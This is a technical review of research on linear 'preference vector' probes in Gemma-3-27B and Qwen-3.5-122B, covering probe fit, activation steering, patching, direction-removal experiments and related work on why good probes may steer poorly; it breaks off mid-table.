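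The encoder baseline is hard to classify as purely descriptive, and the researchers concede that it may pick up some evaluative structure. Using the end of the user's message, the encoder probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the preference vector did. It was also competitive at telling true statements from false ones, a distinction neither probe was trained on. The preference vector separated 500 true and 500 false statements by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen.

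There is also a bias in the other direction, because Gemma may represent the content of a task better than an 8-billion-parameter encoder does. It might encode how difficult a problem is, or how long a good answer would be, and these descriptive facts could help to predict utilities on any topic. A win over the encoder therefore rules out explanations that rely only on content the encoder captures, but not those that rely on content only Gemma captures.

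### Which token is fair to a base model?

The base model is a natural control for this problem because it has the same architecture as the assistant and a similar amount of knowledge. Its activations predict the assistant's utilities fairly well, which is puzzling because a base model has not learnt to act as an assistant with preferences about tasks.

The forum report offers two explanations. Base models may learn to represent what the character they are currently writing values, and later training may reuse those representations for the assistant. Or they may learn complex descriptive features that correlate with value but don't function as values in any decision. The r of 0.63 is consistent with both. The base model's correlation also fell much more than the assistant's between familiar and unfamiliar topics, which suggests that its probe relied more heavily on topic.

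The assistant's advantage over the base model was greatest on harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding. Developers concentrate on these areas when they turn a base model into an assistant. The pattern is consistent with that training creating or sharpening the preferences, but also with it only teaching the model to represent such tasks in more detail.

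A commenter raised a different objection, that the comparison might be unfair to the base model. Chat models learn to use the special tokens that mark the boundary between the user's turn and the model's, but a base model has never trained on them. Probing both models at such a token would put the base model at a disadvantage. The author replied that he had probed the base model at the last token of the prompt itself, and promised to make this clearer. He also planned to try averaging the activations over the whole prompt.

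This answers the immediate objection, but the models are now read at different tokens, which is another difference between the two conditions. The author conceded that no choice of token would fully solve the problem. Even if assistant probes always beat base-model probes, the reason might just be that post-training teaches the model to gather information at the turn boundary. A linear probe reads one vector, so it does better when information that was spread over many tokens is gathered at one. The commenter agreed that comparing base and chat models probably can't separate "better task embedding" from access to the model's own preferences.

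He suggested a cross-model test instead, in which probes are trained on the activations of each of two chat models, A and B, to predict both models' utilities. If A's activations only provide good descriptions of the tasks, they should predict B's utilities about as well as A's, provided that both sets are equally easy to predict. If each model's activations predict its own utilities best, something specific to that model is contributing. The author noted that models tend to have similar preferences, so even a probe that tracked A's own preferences would predict B's. The test therefore needs two models that differ enough, and he said he would look for a suitable pair. Neither the forum report nor the current version includes a result from this test.

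### Refitting without one data source

The fit could also depend on the mixture of tasks. To check this, Gilg and colleagues removed each of the five sources in turn and refitted the utilities. The new utilities of the remaining tasks correlated with the originals at 0.931 to 0.990. Even the lowest value is about the same as the correlation the forum report found between complete repeat runs, so removing a source changes the utilities at most roughly as much as measuring them again.

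The probe's direction was less stable. In the worst case, the cosine similarity between the new and original weight vectors fell to 0.705, an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random vectors with 5,376 entries would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the directions are still closely related, though only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

Rotating a probe by 45 degrees need not change its predictions much. Suppose the activations have two entries that vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. One probe has the weights (1, 0) and another has (1, 1). Their cosine is 1/√2, or 0.707, almost exactly the lowest value in the refits. Yet their predictions correlate at 10/√101, or 0.995, because the second entry varies so little that its weight barely matters. Gilg and colleagues similarly warn against treating a low cosine between probes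 for different personas as proof that the probes read different features.

The cosine is more informative about the vector's use as a steering direction. Steering adds the probe's weights to the residual stream, including any component that contributes nothing to the predictions. Two probes with nearly identical r could therefore have different steering effects. Stable utilities and a high r do not by themselves guarantee a stable direction.

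### Removing the direction and training again

The experiment with repeated removal of the probe's direction is more revealing. Gilg and colleagues ran it on Gemma's activations at layer 32, where each removal changes an activation x to

x′ = x − (x · ŵ) ŵ,

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. After this step the original probe gives every task the same score, so the next probe has to use another direction.

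The correlation r on unseen tasks barely changed throughout, but r on unseen topics fell sharply after the first removal. The unseen-topic r is the mean of 13 correlations, one for each held-out topic, so it isn't directly comparable to the pooled 0.834. It is also a stricter measure, because a correlation within one topic doesn't reflect whether the probe predicts that topic's average utility correctly. After the first removal, the probes were largely unable to order tasks within an unseen topic.

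As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose the activations contain one general signal for how favourable a task is, along with many features for particular subjects, such as geometry or phishing. The first probe uses the general signal. Once that signal is removed, the next probe can still learn that geometry problems tend to have high utilities and phishing requests low ones. It will do well on new geometry problems and phishing requests. But if the training set contains no maths, the geometry feature never varies there and the ridge penalty leaves its weight near zero, so the probe has no basis for ranking one maths problem above another.

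r can also stay high after the removal without the new probe finding a second kind of information. A probe's weight vector can differ from the direction in which the model encodes a signal, because the weights also have to cancel noise. Suppose one entry of the activation is v + n and another is n, where v is the general signal and n is noise. The weights (1, −1) recover v exactly. Removing that direction leaves only the average of the two entries, which is proportional to v + 2n. If the standard deviation of n is a fifth of that of v, a new probe would still correlate with v at 0.93, because the average is a noisier copy of the same signal.

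But a noisier copy of a general signal should still work on new topics, at least if the noise there is similar. The collapse across topics therefore counts against this explanation and supports the researchers' interpretation that the later directions encode topic-specific confounds.

The experiment shows why r on unseen tasks is a weak test. The first and second probes would score almost equally well on it, and a researcher who had found only the second would have no reason to doubt it. Noise in the utilities does not cause this problem, and a larger test set from the same pool would not fix it, because every added task would come from a topic that both probes were trained on. Testing r on unseen topics does separate the two probes. The 0.834 on unseen topics is therefore better evidence for the preference vector than the higher 0.867 on unseen tasks, even if descriptive features common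 to all topics contribute to the 0.834.

When Gilg and colleagues applied the second direction to activations under various persona prompts, it tracked the personas' utilities almost as well as the first, with a median r of 0.55 compared with 0.58. Purely topic-specific features might explain this when a persona keeps much of the assistant's ranking and the tasks come from familiar topics, but the result is harder to explain that way when the persona reverses the ranking. They conclude that at least two directions carry the changes in preference that personas produce.

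## Steering Gemma-3-27B: from a 17-point shift to near-complete control

The preference vector's r of 0.834 on unseen topics means it carries information about what Gemma-3-27B will choose, but the model might not use that information when it chooses. To test this, Gilg and colleagues change the activations along the vector while the model reads a pair of tasks, and measure how its choices change. In the earlier forum report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, steering moved choices by about 17 percentage points, which the author described as weak evidence. In the current version, steering moves the probability that the model picks the steered task from about 0.01 to about 0.99.

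### Raising one task and lowering the other

To raise task A and lower task B, the researchers change the residual-stream vector h at one layer to

h + c·N·ŵ at the tokens of task A, and h − c·N·ŵ at the tokens of task B,

where ŵ is the preference vector scaled to length 1, N is the average length of the residual-stream vectors at that layer, and c is the steering strength. The rest of the prompt stays as it was.

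A strength of 0.05 is a larger change than it sounds because the whole change goes in one direction. A vector of length N with 5,376 entries typically has a component of N/√5376, or 1.4% of N, along a randomly chosen direction, so a change of 5% of N is more than three times as large. Activations may well vary more along the preference vector than along a random direction, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how unusual the steered activations are.

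Each pair appears in both orders, and steering task A at −0.05 is the same edit as steering task B at +0.05. The values at the two ends of the range, 0.01 and 0.99, are therefore the same finding: the model picks the positively steered task 99% of the time.

In the forum report, the random-direction control changed choices by −0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the 17-point shift is far larger than random directions produce. But this control isn't very demanding, because a random direction in such a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to every direction the model has learnt to use. A probe for task length or difficulty would be a stricter control, since its direction would also carry information the model has computed.

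### Why the effect grew

The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Forum report | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the main probe (r) | 0.86 | 0.867 |
| Layer steered | 31 | 23 |
| Task pairs | 300 borderline pairs | 150 pairs, balanced between harmful and harmless tasks |
| Strength | 0.03 | up to 0.06 |
| Effect on choice | about 17 points | from about 0.01 to about 0.99 |

It isn't clear whether the 17-point shift is measured from the unsteered model or between negative and positive steering. If it's measured from the unsteered model, the difference between negative and positive steering would be about 34 points, still only about a third of the later result.

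The probe's fit hardly changed, and the probe at the steered layer fits about as well as the main one, so fit can't explain the difference in steering. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe fit better but had almost no steering effect, which also suggests that fit is a poor predictor of steering effect.

The choice of pairs should have favoured the earlier experiment, which used pairs where the model picked task A between 20% and 80% of the time. Such pairs should be the easiest to shift. The later set includes pairs of one harmful and one harmless task, where Gemma normally has a strong preference. Some of the earlier pairs may have looked borderline only because the model always picks whichever task comes first, and steering has to overcome that strong position bias. But even if half of the 300 pairs were like this and never moved, the other half would have moved by only 34 points on average.

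Doubling the steering strength isn't enough either. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how steering changes the log-odds of a target concept, ln(P / (1 − P)), in two smaller models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in *Why Steering Works*. The log-odds grew roughly linearly at small strengths, then more slowly, then flattened. If steering moves an evenly split pair to 67%, the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.71. Doubling the log-odds gives 1.42, or about 80%, but reaching 99% takes 4.6. In the forum report, the effect had also peaked by a strength of 0.03, so stronger steering at layer 31 would not have helped.

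The choice of layer is the best-supported explanation for the difference in steering effect. Gilg and colleagues steered at each of 20 layers separately, using the probe trained at that layer and a strength of 0.05. The effect rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at 23 and collapsed above layer 35. They treat layers 17 to 26 as the range in which steering works. The probes predict preferences best at later layers, with the highest r at layers 29 to 32, depending on the token. The experiment in the forum report used layer 31, the layer with the best fit, which is outside the range where steering works.

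However, moving from layer 31 to layer 23 in this sweep changes both the vector and the layer where the researchers add it, because probes from early and late layers point in different directions. Adding the layer-32 vector at layer 23, and vice versa, would separate the two effects. Without that test, the best evidence that the layer itself matters comes from an experiment that doesn't use the probe.

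### When the choice reaches the end of the message

Gilg and colleagues tried to find where in the network the model's choice is represented just before it answers. They used activation patching: they ran a pair of tasks in one order, saved the residual stream at the end-of-turn token, and pasted it into the same token of a prompt with the tasks in reverse order. They tested all 4,950 pairs of 100 tasks in both orders, with five trials per order. Pasting in the saved vectors at all layers changed the model's answer in 56.9% of 9,611 usable cases.

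They then patched one layer at a time, on 932 prompts per layer. Patching had almost no effect up to layer 24. The effect rose over layers 25 to 27, stayed above half from 28 to 34, and fell to nearly zero at layer 35. Early patches probably fail because later layers still bring information from the task tokens to the end-of-turn token, and this outweighs the patch. From layer 35 on, the model has already passed the choice to the tokens that start the answer, so changing the end-of-turn token has little effect.

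These layers fit the steering results well. Steering changes the task tokens, so it has to happen before the information leaves them. The steering window ends at layer 26, and patching the end-of-turn token starts to work at layers 25 to 27. By layer 31, the layer used for steering in the forum report, much of the information had probably left the task tokens.

Another experiment in the forum report shows a similar pattern. The model rated 200 single tasks in three answer formats while it was steered at or near layer 31. Adding the vector at the task's tokens had no noticeable effect, but adding it at the marker that opens the model's turn clearly changed the ratings in two of the three formats, from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". This late in the network, steering worked better at the end of the prompt than at the task itself.

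The pasted vector could carry the position of the preferred task ("the second one"), its identity ("the maths problem"), or both. To find out which, Gilg and colleagues ran further tests on 200 prompts where ordinary patching changed the answer 84% of the time. The rate in the full experiment was 57%, so the answers to these prompts are probably easier to change than most. Renaming the options from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2" lowered the rate only to 75%, so the vector doesn't simply hold the letter the model is about to write. Replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to 31%, and replacing only one gave rates in between. The researchers conclude that a signal for position accounts for the 31%, and that a signal for the particular task accounts for the other 53 points.

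The second part of this conclusion doesn't seem to follow from the design. Suppose the model prefers a maths problem to an essay in both orders, and the maths problem comes second in the saved run but first in the new prompt. The model will switch to the essay, which is now second, if the pasted vector carries position, but will stay with the maths problem if the vector carries identity. Because the order is reversed, the two signals always favour different tasks.

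The drop to 31% shows that the content of the tasks matters, but it could have other causes. With unrelated tasks, the model's ordinary answer may already match the position in the pasted vector, leaving nothing to change, unless the researchers excluded such prompts. They call the evidence for a stored choice tentative. This evidence also concerns the whole vector of 5,376 entries, so it can't show that the preference vector is the part that carries the choice.

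### Strength, coherence and tuned settings

We can learn about preferences from steering only if the model can still give a sensible answer. For every kind of intervention they tried, Xu and colleagues found that increasing the strength moved the model further towards the target concept but made it less able to produce a valid response. They call this ability "utility", which is unrelated to the utilities of tasks. They suggest that a model's activations normally stay close to a small region of the space, and that later layers handle activations outside it badly. A small push changes an activation's content, but a large enough one also takes it out of the region. This would account for the peak at 0.03 in the forum report, whose author found that responses lost coherence beyond 0.05. The region is an assumption of Xu and colleagues' model, although the curves they derive from it fit their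 measurements closely.

In the current version, a language model judges whether each response is grammatical and on topic. When Gilg and colleagues steered both tasks at layer 25, adding the vector only to the task descriptions, 95% to 100% of responses passed at strengths up to 0.05, and about 90% passed at 0.10. When they added the vector at every token instead, 11% of responses were incoherent at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10.

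At layer 23, between 89% and 92% of the responses contained a readable choice at every strength from 0 to 0.06. Steering therefore didn't cause the unreadable answers, but the reported probabilities appear to leave them out. Even if a tenth of the answers were missing and all of them would have gone against the steering, the model would still pick the raised task 89% of the time and the swing would be 0.78 instead of 0.98, so missing answers can't explain the result.

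The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the range of strengths after seeing results, and that some tasks appear both in the data used to calibrate the strength and in the evaluation. Both could inflate the effect, because the best of several settings is usually ahead partly by luck. A proportion based on 150 independent pairs has a standard error of at most √(0.25/150), or about 4 points. The luckiest of 20 equally good settings would typically score about two standard errors, or 8 points, too high, which is small compared with a swing of 98 points.

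The tuning matters more for predicting how well the method will work elsewhere. The method achieved a swing of 0.99 on Gemma after the researchers had found a good layer and strength. Using the layer with the best fit, as in the forum report, would have produced a much smaller swing. In a comparison with Qwen, Gilg and colleagues give Gemma's swing as 0.94, probably because that comparison uses a strength of 0.05.

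### One task at a time, and six personas

Steering both tasks at once can't show whether the effect comes from raising one or lowering the other. When Gilg and colleagues steered only one task's tokens at layer 23, the swing was 0.498, about half the swing from steering both. The forum report also mentions that steering a single task had an effect, though smaller than its 17-point shift.

If at least one task in the pair was harmful, adding and subtracting the vector had about equally large effects. With two harmless tasks, almost the whole effect came from subtracting, and adding the vector to one task hardly raised its chance of being chosen above 0.5. An earlier analysis had found subtraction two to three times as strong as addition overall, but its sample consisted largely of harmless pairs. Once the sample was balanced, the difference remained only in those pairs.

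Perhaps the default assistant already values harmless tasks so highly that a further increase makes little difference. The results for an evil persona support this idea. When the prompt describes a sadist who finds constructive work disgusting, adding the vector to one of two harmless tasks raises its probability above 0.7. If this persona places a low value on harmless tasks, the vector has more room to raise it.

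The researchers tested the default assistant's vector on six personas: the sadist, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience. With both tasks steered, the average swing was about 0.90. The sadist's probability of choosing the steered task ranged from 0.059 to 0.941, even though its utilities correlate negatively with the assistant's.

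The sadist chose the harmless task when the researchers applied positive steering to that task. If the vector only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, positive steering should have pushed the sadist towards the harmful task wherever they applied it. They also moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, to which the model had replied "Understood." The range became 0.099 to 0.901, a swing of 0.80 instead of 0.88, so the effect doesn't depend on having the persona and the tasks in the same message.

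Gilg and colleagues concede that the vector could still work by drawing the model's attention to a task without making the model value it more. Either effect would look the same in a choice between two tasks. Salience is a weaker explanation for the ratings in the forum report, because the prompt contained only one task and the model's opinion of it improved. In the current version, self-reported willingness to do a task went from 0 to 12 on a 1-to-10 scale. The 12 also suggests that strong steering pushes the model outside its ordinary range of answers.

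### Removing the direction

Steering adds a vector to the activations. To test whether the model depends on what is normally there, Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector's direction from every token's activations while the model read and answered the prompts. They had used the same subtraction, x − (x · ŵ)ŵ, on recorded activations when training successive probes, but here the later layers take the result as input. They ran each pair three times with different random seeds and compared the majority choice with that of the unmodified model.

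The two agreed on 98% to 99% of pairs at every layer tested, including layer 23, where steering works best. When the researchers removed five random directions in the same way, agreement was between 75% and 96%. Removing the direction that predicts and steers the model's choices therefore reduced agreement less than removing a random one.

Their proposed explanation is that many directions contribute to a choice, so the model can do without any one of them, while a random direction may disturb several that it uses.

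The first part is plausible, since a second probe did almost as well on familiar topics after the first direction was removed. Suppose two tasks differ in utility by 2, with ten directions contributing 0.2 each. By Thurstone's formula, the model picks the better task with probability Φ(2), or 0.98. Removing one direction reduces the difference to 1.8 and the probability to 0.96, so the majority choice almost never changes. But if steering shifts that direction's contribution by −4.3, the difference becomes −2.3 and the probability falls to 0.01. Steering can therefore control a choice through a direction that normally contributes only a tenth of the difference.

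The second part is less convincing. A random direction overlaps only very slightly with any useful direction. On average, removing it takes away 1/5,376 of a vector's squared length and the same share of any particular signal. That should hardly affect choices, yet a quarter of them changed. Random variation between runs can't be the reason, because the same procedure changed only 1% to 2% of choices when it removed the preference vector.

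The size of the change might be the reason. All the directions have length 1, but the amount removed, x · ŵ, also depends on the activation. Suppose the residual-stream vectors share a large constant part that carries no information about the task. A random direction would partly overlap with it, and removing the overlap would shift every token away from what later layers normally receive. The preference vector could be nearly at right angles to the constant part, since a constant doesn't help predict differences between tasks. Setting the component along each direction to its average instead of zero would test this, because it removes only what varies and leaves the constant part in place. If random directions then no longer had an effect, the comparison would be weak evidence about which directions the model uses to choose.

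Random directions change many choices here but have no effect in steering because the two experiments use different measures. Steering measures an average shift towards one task, so choices that flip in opposite directions cancel out. This experiment measures agreement with the unmodified model, which falls with every flip.

Gilg and colleagues also mention a simpler reading, that any one direction out of 5,376 is too little to matter. They consider this consistent with the data, but random directions changed 4% to 25% of choices, so removing a single direction can clearly matter.

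The measure of agreement is also rather insensitive. In the example above, suppose that the preference vector supplied half of the difference of 2. Removing it would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.84, and the majority of three runs would change in about 7% of such pairs, which the experiment would probably have detected. But if the difference were 4, removing half of it would leave 2, and the majority would almost never change. The preference vector could therefore supply much of the difference in pairs with a clear favourite without the experiment detecting it. A better test would compare the choice probabilities themselves, on closely matched pairs and with more runs.

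In a comment on the forum report, its author set two conditions for an evaluative representation: it has to encode a value the system places on something and play a causal role in how the system selects actions. Steering shows that changing the preference vector changes Gemma's choices. To meet the second condition, those choices would also have to depend on the vector, or on a set of directions that includes it, when nobody intervenes. The removal experiment found no such dependence on the single direction. Gilg and colleagues suggest removing several directions at once. If that made the model's choices erratic but left its answers coherent, and an equally large change along other directions did not have this effect, that would be good evidence that the model normally uses the removed directions to choose.

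## Qwen-3.5-122B: a better fit with almost no steering effect, and why that can happen

Gilg and colleagues also tried to steer Qwen-3.5-122B in a small pilot, which they report as a negative result. Qwen's probe at layer 38 fits held-out utilities better than Gemma's probe at layer 23 (r = 0.946 versus 0.874), but at a strength of 0.05 the steering swing was 0.06 on Qwen and 0.94 on Gemma.

The pilot followed the Gemma procedure, with ten task pairs and six layers. A language model judged which task each answer addressed.

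| Layer | Depth | Swing at 0.05 | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | −0.05 | 12% |
| 24 | 50% | 0.02 | 20% |
| 28 | 58% | 0.03 | 17% |
| 33 | 69% | 0.01 | 15% |
| 38 | 79% | 0.06 | 20% |
| 43 | 90% | 0.00 | 17% |

The refusal rates are three to four times what is typical for Gemma. To check whether 0.05 was too weak for Qwen, the researchers raised the strength at layer 38 to 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 and did not rise steadily.

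### What ten pairs can show

The six swings in the table have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.04. If the vector had no effect at any layer, that spread would be noise, and the largest of the six swings would on average be about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.06. So the swing at layer 38 is no bigger than the largest swing expected by chance among six layers. But all the swings at that layer are positive, including the four at higher strengths, so a small real effect is quite possible.

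The same ten pairs were probably used at every layer, in which case this spread doesn't capture how much the effect differs between pairs. Suppose the vector fully controls the choice in a share p of all pairs and has no effect on the rest. A sample of ten contains no controllable pair with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.26. At the layers it sampled, the pilot therefore rules out a swing like Gemma's but not an average swing of about a quarter.

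It is harder to say how much weaker the push on Qwen was, because the swing is a difference between probabilities, and these move little when the model strongly prefers one task. Suppose steering adds s to the log-odds of a task at positive strength and subtracts s at negative strength. For two evenly matched tasks, a swing of 0.94 requires an s of about 3.5 and a swing of 0.06 requires 0.12, which is 29 times less. If the model picks its favourite 99% of the time without steering, the same swings require about 7.3 and 1.9, a factor of four. The pilot drew its pairs from the general test pool rather than selecting evenly matched ones, so the fifteenfold gap in swing could mean either a modest difference in push or a huge one. A weak push would have been much easier to detect with evenly matched pairs.

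### The layers that the pilot skipped

The depths in the table imply that Qwen has 48 layers. Gemma's steering window, layers 17 to 26 of 62, covers about 27% to 42% of the depth. The same range in Qwen is about layers 13 to 20. The pilot tested layers 12 and 24 but none between them, so it missed the whole range where the Gemma results suggest steering would have an effect.

The headline comparison is also between Qwen's best layer for prediction and Gemma's best layer for steering. Qwen's layer 38 is at 79% of the model's depth. This corresponds to layer 49 in Gemma, where the effect of steering had already collapsed, so a pilot on Gemma restricted to that depth would also have been negative. Three of Qwen's other sampled layers, at 58%, 69% and 90%, have the same problem. Only layers 12 and 24 are near Gemma's window, and both are outside it.

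The test of higher strengths has the same weakness, because the researchers ran it only at layer 38. If Qwen works like Gemma, the information about each task has moved out of the task's own tokens well before that layer, which would explain why the swing barely changed when the strength increased fortyfold. Running the same range of strengths at layer 17 would have been far more informative.

The pilot therefore shows that the layer with the best fit on Qwen is a bad place to steer, as was already true of Gemma. It doesn't show that Qwen's preference vector fails to steer.

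### The mixture-of-experts explanation

Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture may be the reason. Gemma is a dense model, so every token uses all the weights in every layer. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The "A10B" in Qwen's full name means that it uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters per token.

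The router scores the experts by multiplying the token's activation vector by a matrix R and picks those with the highest scores. Adding a steering vector v to the activation changes the scores by Rv, which may send the token to different experts. This changes the rest of the computation in ways unrelated to the concept behind v. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) removed the part of v that affects the scores, corrected the drift in later routers, and raised average accuracy on a truthfulness benchmark from 41.0% to 58.6% across six mixture-of-experts models. Other methods steer the router directly. *SteerMoE*, which Gilg and colleagues cite, switches chosen experts on or off, and *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a method that nudges the router towards experts associated with a dominant language, in the middle layers only.

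This makes the explanation plausible, but nothing in the pilot supports it over other explanations. Qwen differs from Gemma in size, developer and training as well as architecture, and Gilg and colleagues steered the two models at different depths. They also did not report whether the added vector changed which experts Qwen used. If steering disrupts the routing, the disruption should grow with steering strength, so weak steering should work at least a little before the disruption takes over. They call their results consistent with earlier findings on mixture-of-experts models and decline to draw further conclusions from one model and a small pilot.

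### Why the best probe need not be the best steering direction

Even at the right layer of a dense model, a probe that predicts well may steer weakly. The probe is fitted to separate high values from low ones as cleanly as possible, and the direction that does this may not be the one that changes the model's behaviour most. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using true and false answers to questions as one concept and positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses as the other.

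The simplest direction for such a concept is the difference d between the average activations of the two classes. It is a common choice for steering. A better probe also takes into account the within-class covariance C, a matrix that records how much activations vary among texts of the same class and which entries vary together. Sadeghi and Becker connect the two with a family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹ d,

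where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the inverse of C turns the weights away from directions in which texts of the same class differ a lot, since this variation blurs the boundary between the classes. When λ is very large, C hardly matters and w(λ) points along d. The researchers express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance of an activation entry, and tried values from a thousandth of τ to a thousand times τ, plus d itself.

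They scored each direction on probing and steering. The probing score is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, where guessing gives 0.5. For steering, they added the direction to the residual stream and measured the change in the output. On truthfulness, they measured the change in the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the most likely false one. On sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

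A direction could do best on the steering test just by disrupting the model more, so they compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and set each direction's strength to produce the same divergence. Gilg and colleagues instead fix the length of the added vector, so two of their directions could have very different side effects at the same strength.

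In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, where it scored 0.96 to 0.98. At d, the scores fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to d. On truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the output only 21% to 64% as far as d did at the same level of side effects.

The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for a total of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering lay further towards d than the best range for probing. Their rule allows the two ranges to overlap, but they were fully separate in 55 cases. The one exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where d had no useful steering effect.

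The sentiment results were less clear at first. The best probe steered about as well as d, and an intermediate direction beat d by 27% to 56%. But the probe had been trained on long extracts from the reviews, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When the researchers trained the probe on the steering prompts, the direction at λ = τ steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as d. The intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The best directions for probing and steering still differed, but the earlier result about exactly where the best steering direction lies did not hold.

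### How correlated noise turns a probe away

Sadeghi and Becker also give a first-order formula for the loss. If the output responds only to the part of the push that lies along d, then at a fixed side effect

effect of w(λ) / effect of d ≈ (a(λ) / a(d)) · cos(w(λ), d),

where a(λ) and a(d) are the strengths at which the two directions use up the budget. At the probing end, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along d. The greater strength therefore made up for only part of the loss. For truthfulness on Llama, the formula predicts 38% of d's effect at λ = τ, compared with a measured 21%, and 96% at 100τ, compared with 100%. Over the whole family, predicted and measured curves correlate at 0.91 or more. The formula does worse on sentiment, where intermediate directions in Llama and Qwen steered more strongly than it predicts, so some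 of the push at right angles to d must have helped as well.

A small example shows where the low cosine comes from. Suppose that an activation has only two entries,

x₁ = v + 3f + e and x₂ = f,

where v is the task's utility, f is some other property of the text, such as its length, and e is noise. All three vary independently, v with a standard deviation of 2 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. Only x₁ varies with utility, but the best linear probe also uses x₂, to cancel f. It computes x₁ − 3x₂, which equals v + e and correlates with utility at 0.89. On its own, x₁ manages only 0.53.

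Now suppose that the later layers base the model's choice on x₁ alone. A push of length 1 along (1, 0) raises x₁ by 1. A push of the same length along the probe's weights is (0.32, −0.95), which raises x₁ by 0.32 and mostly lowers x₂. The better probe is about a third as good for steering, and it also changes how the model represents length, which may have side effects. Adding λ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix moves gradually from one direction to the other:

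| λ | Weights | r with utility | Effect of a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −3) | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 1 | (1, −1.5) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 5 | (1, −0.5) | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The last column depends on the assumption about the later layers. If they computed x₁ − 3x₂, as the probe does, a unit push along the probe's weights would change the result by 3.16, and one along (1, 0) would change it by 1. The best probe would then also be the best steering direction. The recorded activations and utilities are the same in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by intervening.

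### From two classes to utilities

Preference vectors come from ridge regression on a continuous utility rather than from two classes, but the algebra is nearly the same. For n training tasks, the weights that minimise the ridge objective satisfy

w = (Cₓ + (α/n) I)⁻¹ g,

where Cₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations and g is the list of covariances between each activation entry and the utility. As α grows, the α/n term swamps Cₓ, and w turns towards g while shrinking in length. With only two possible utilities, g would be a multiple of d. Cₓ would then differ from the within-class covariance only by a term along d, which changes the length of the solution and leaves its direction alone. So in the two-class case, ridge regression produces exactly the family of Sadeghi and Becker, with λ equal to α/n, and for ordinary utilities g takes the place of d.

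If preferences behave like truthfulness, choosing α by validation fit, as Gilg and colleagues did, selects a direction that predicts well but is worse for steering. This is an inference, because Sadeghi and Becker did not test preference vectors. They studied two-class concepts in models with at most 12 billion parameters, and they steered from the last prompt token onward rather than at the task tokens.

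The Gemma results also limit how much the argument can explain. Gemma's ridge vector gave nearly complete control over choices even though its α was chosen for fit, so a direction chosen for prediction can steer well. For the argument to explain Qwen, Qwen's probe would have to point much further away from g than Gemma's does, and nobody has reported that angle for either model. More strength should also overcome a low cosine. If a third of the push is effective, tripling the strength restores the lost effect, unless the rest of the push makes the model incoherent first. At layer 38 the researchers went to forty times the original strength without success, so a badly tilted vector is unlikely to be the main problem there. At the other five layers they tried only a strength of 0.05, and a tilt could well have hidden an effect.

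Testing this would take little work because the activations and utilities already exist. One could compute g directly, or retrain the probe with a much larger α, and steer with the result. Gemma's validation fit barely changed over a wide range of α, so the probe's direction can change somewhat without predicting much worse. Gilg and colleagues note that they did not try other ways of fitting the probe.

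*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes another way to trade a little fit for better steering. The method identifies the directions at a layer that most influence later computation, then trains the probe only within the space they span. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. An ordinary probe evidently gains those last few points from parts of the activation that have little effect on later layers.

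A measure of what the output responds to may therefore predict steering better than fit does. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports one such measure for 24 pairs of opposed concepts: how well the concept at a given layer lines up with the matrix that turns the model's final activations into words. Across five models, the peak of this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. The measure probably wouldn't carry over directly to preferences between tasks, because the vector acts on the task's tokens and later layers have to turn its effect into a choice of "Task A" or "Task B".

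Other research has also found a gap between prediction and control. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on agents that call software tools, where a probe scored 99% on the same kind of measure that Sadeghi and Becker use, but the model still failed to act. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which adding vectors to a model's activations makes it perform a task, although applying the model's output matrix to those activations doesn't reveal the answer. A high or low score on one way of reading a direction therefore doesn't prove whether that direction can steer the model.

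### Where other models can be steered

Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep is relevant to the remaining question of Qwen's skipped layers. The table shows how steering along d affected truthfulness at five of their ten depths, and the last column gives the range of the three models' best probing scores.

| Depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.89–0.93 |
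| 31% | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.93–0.95 |
| 44% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.96–0.97 |
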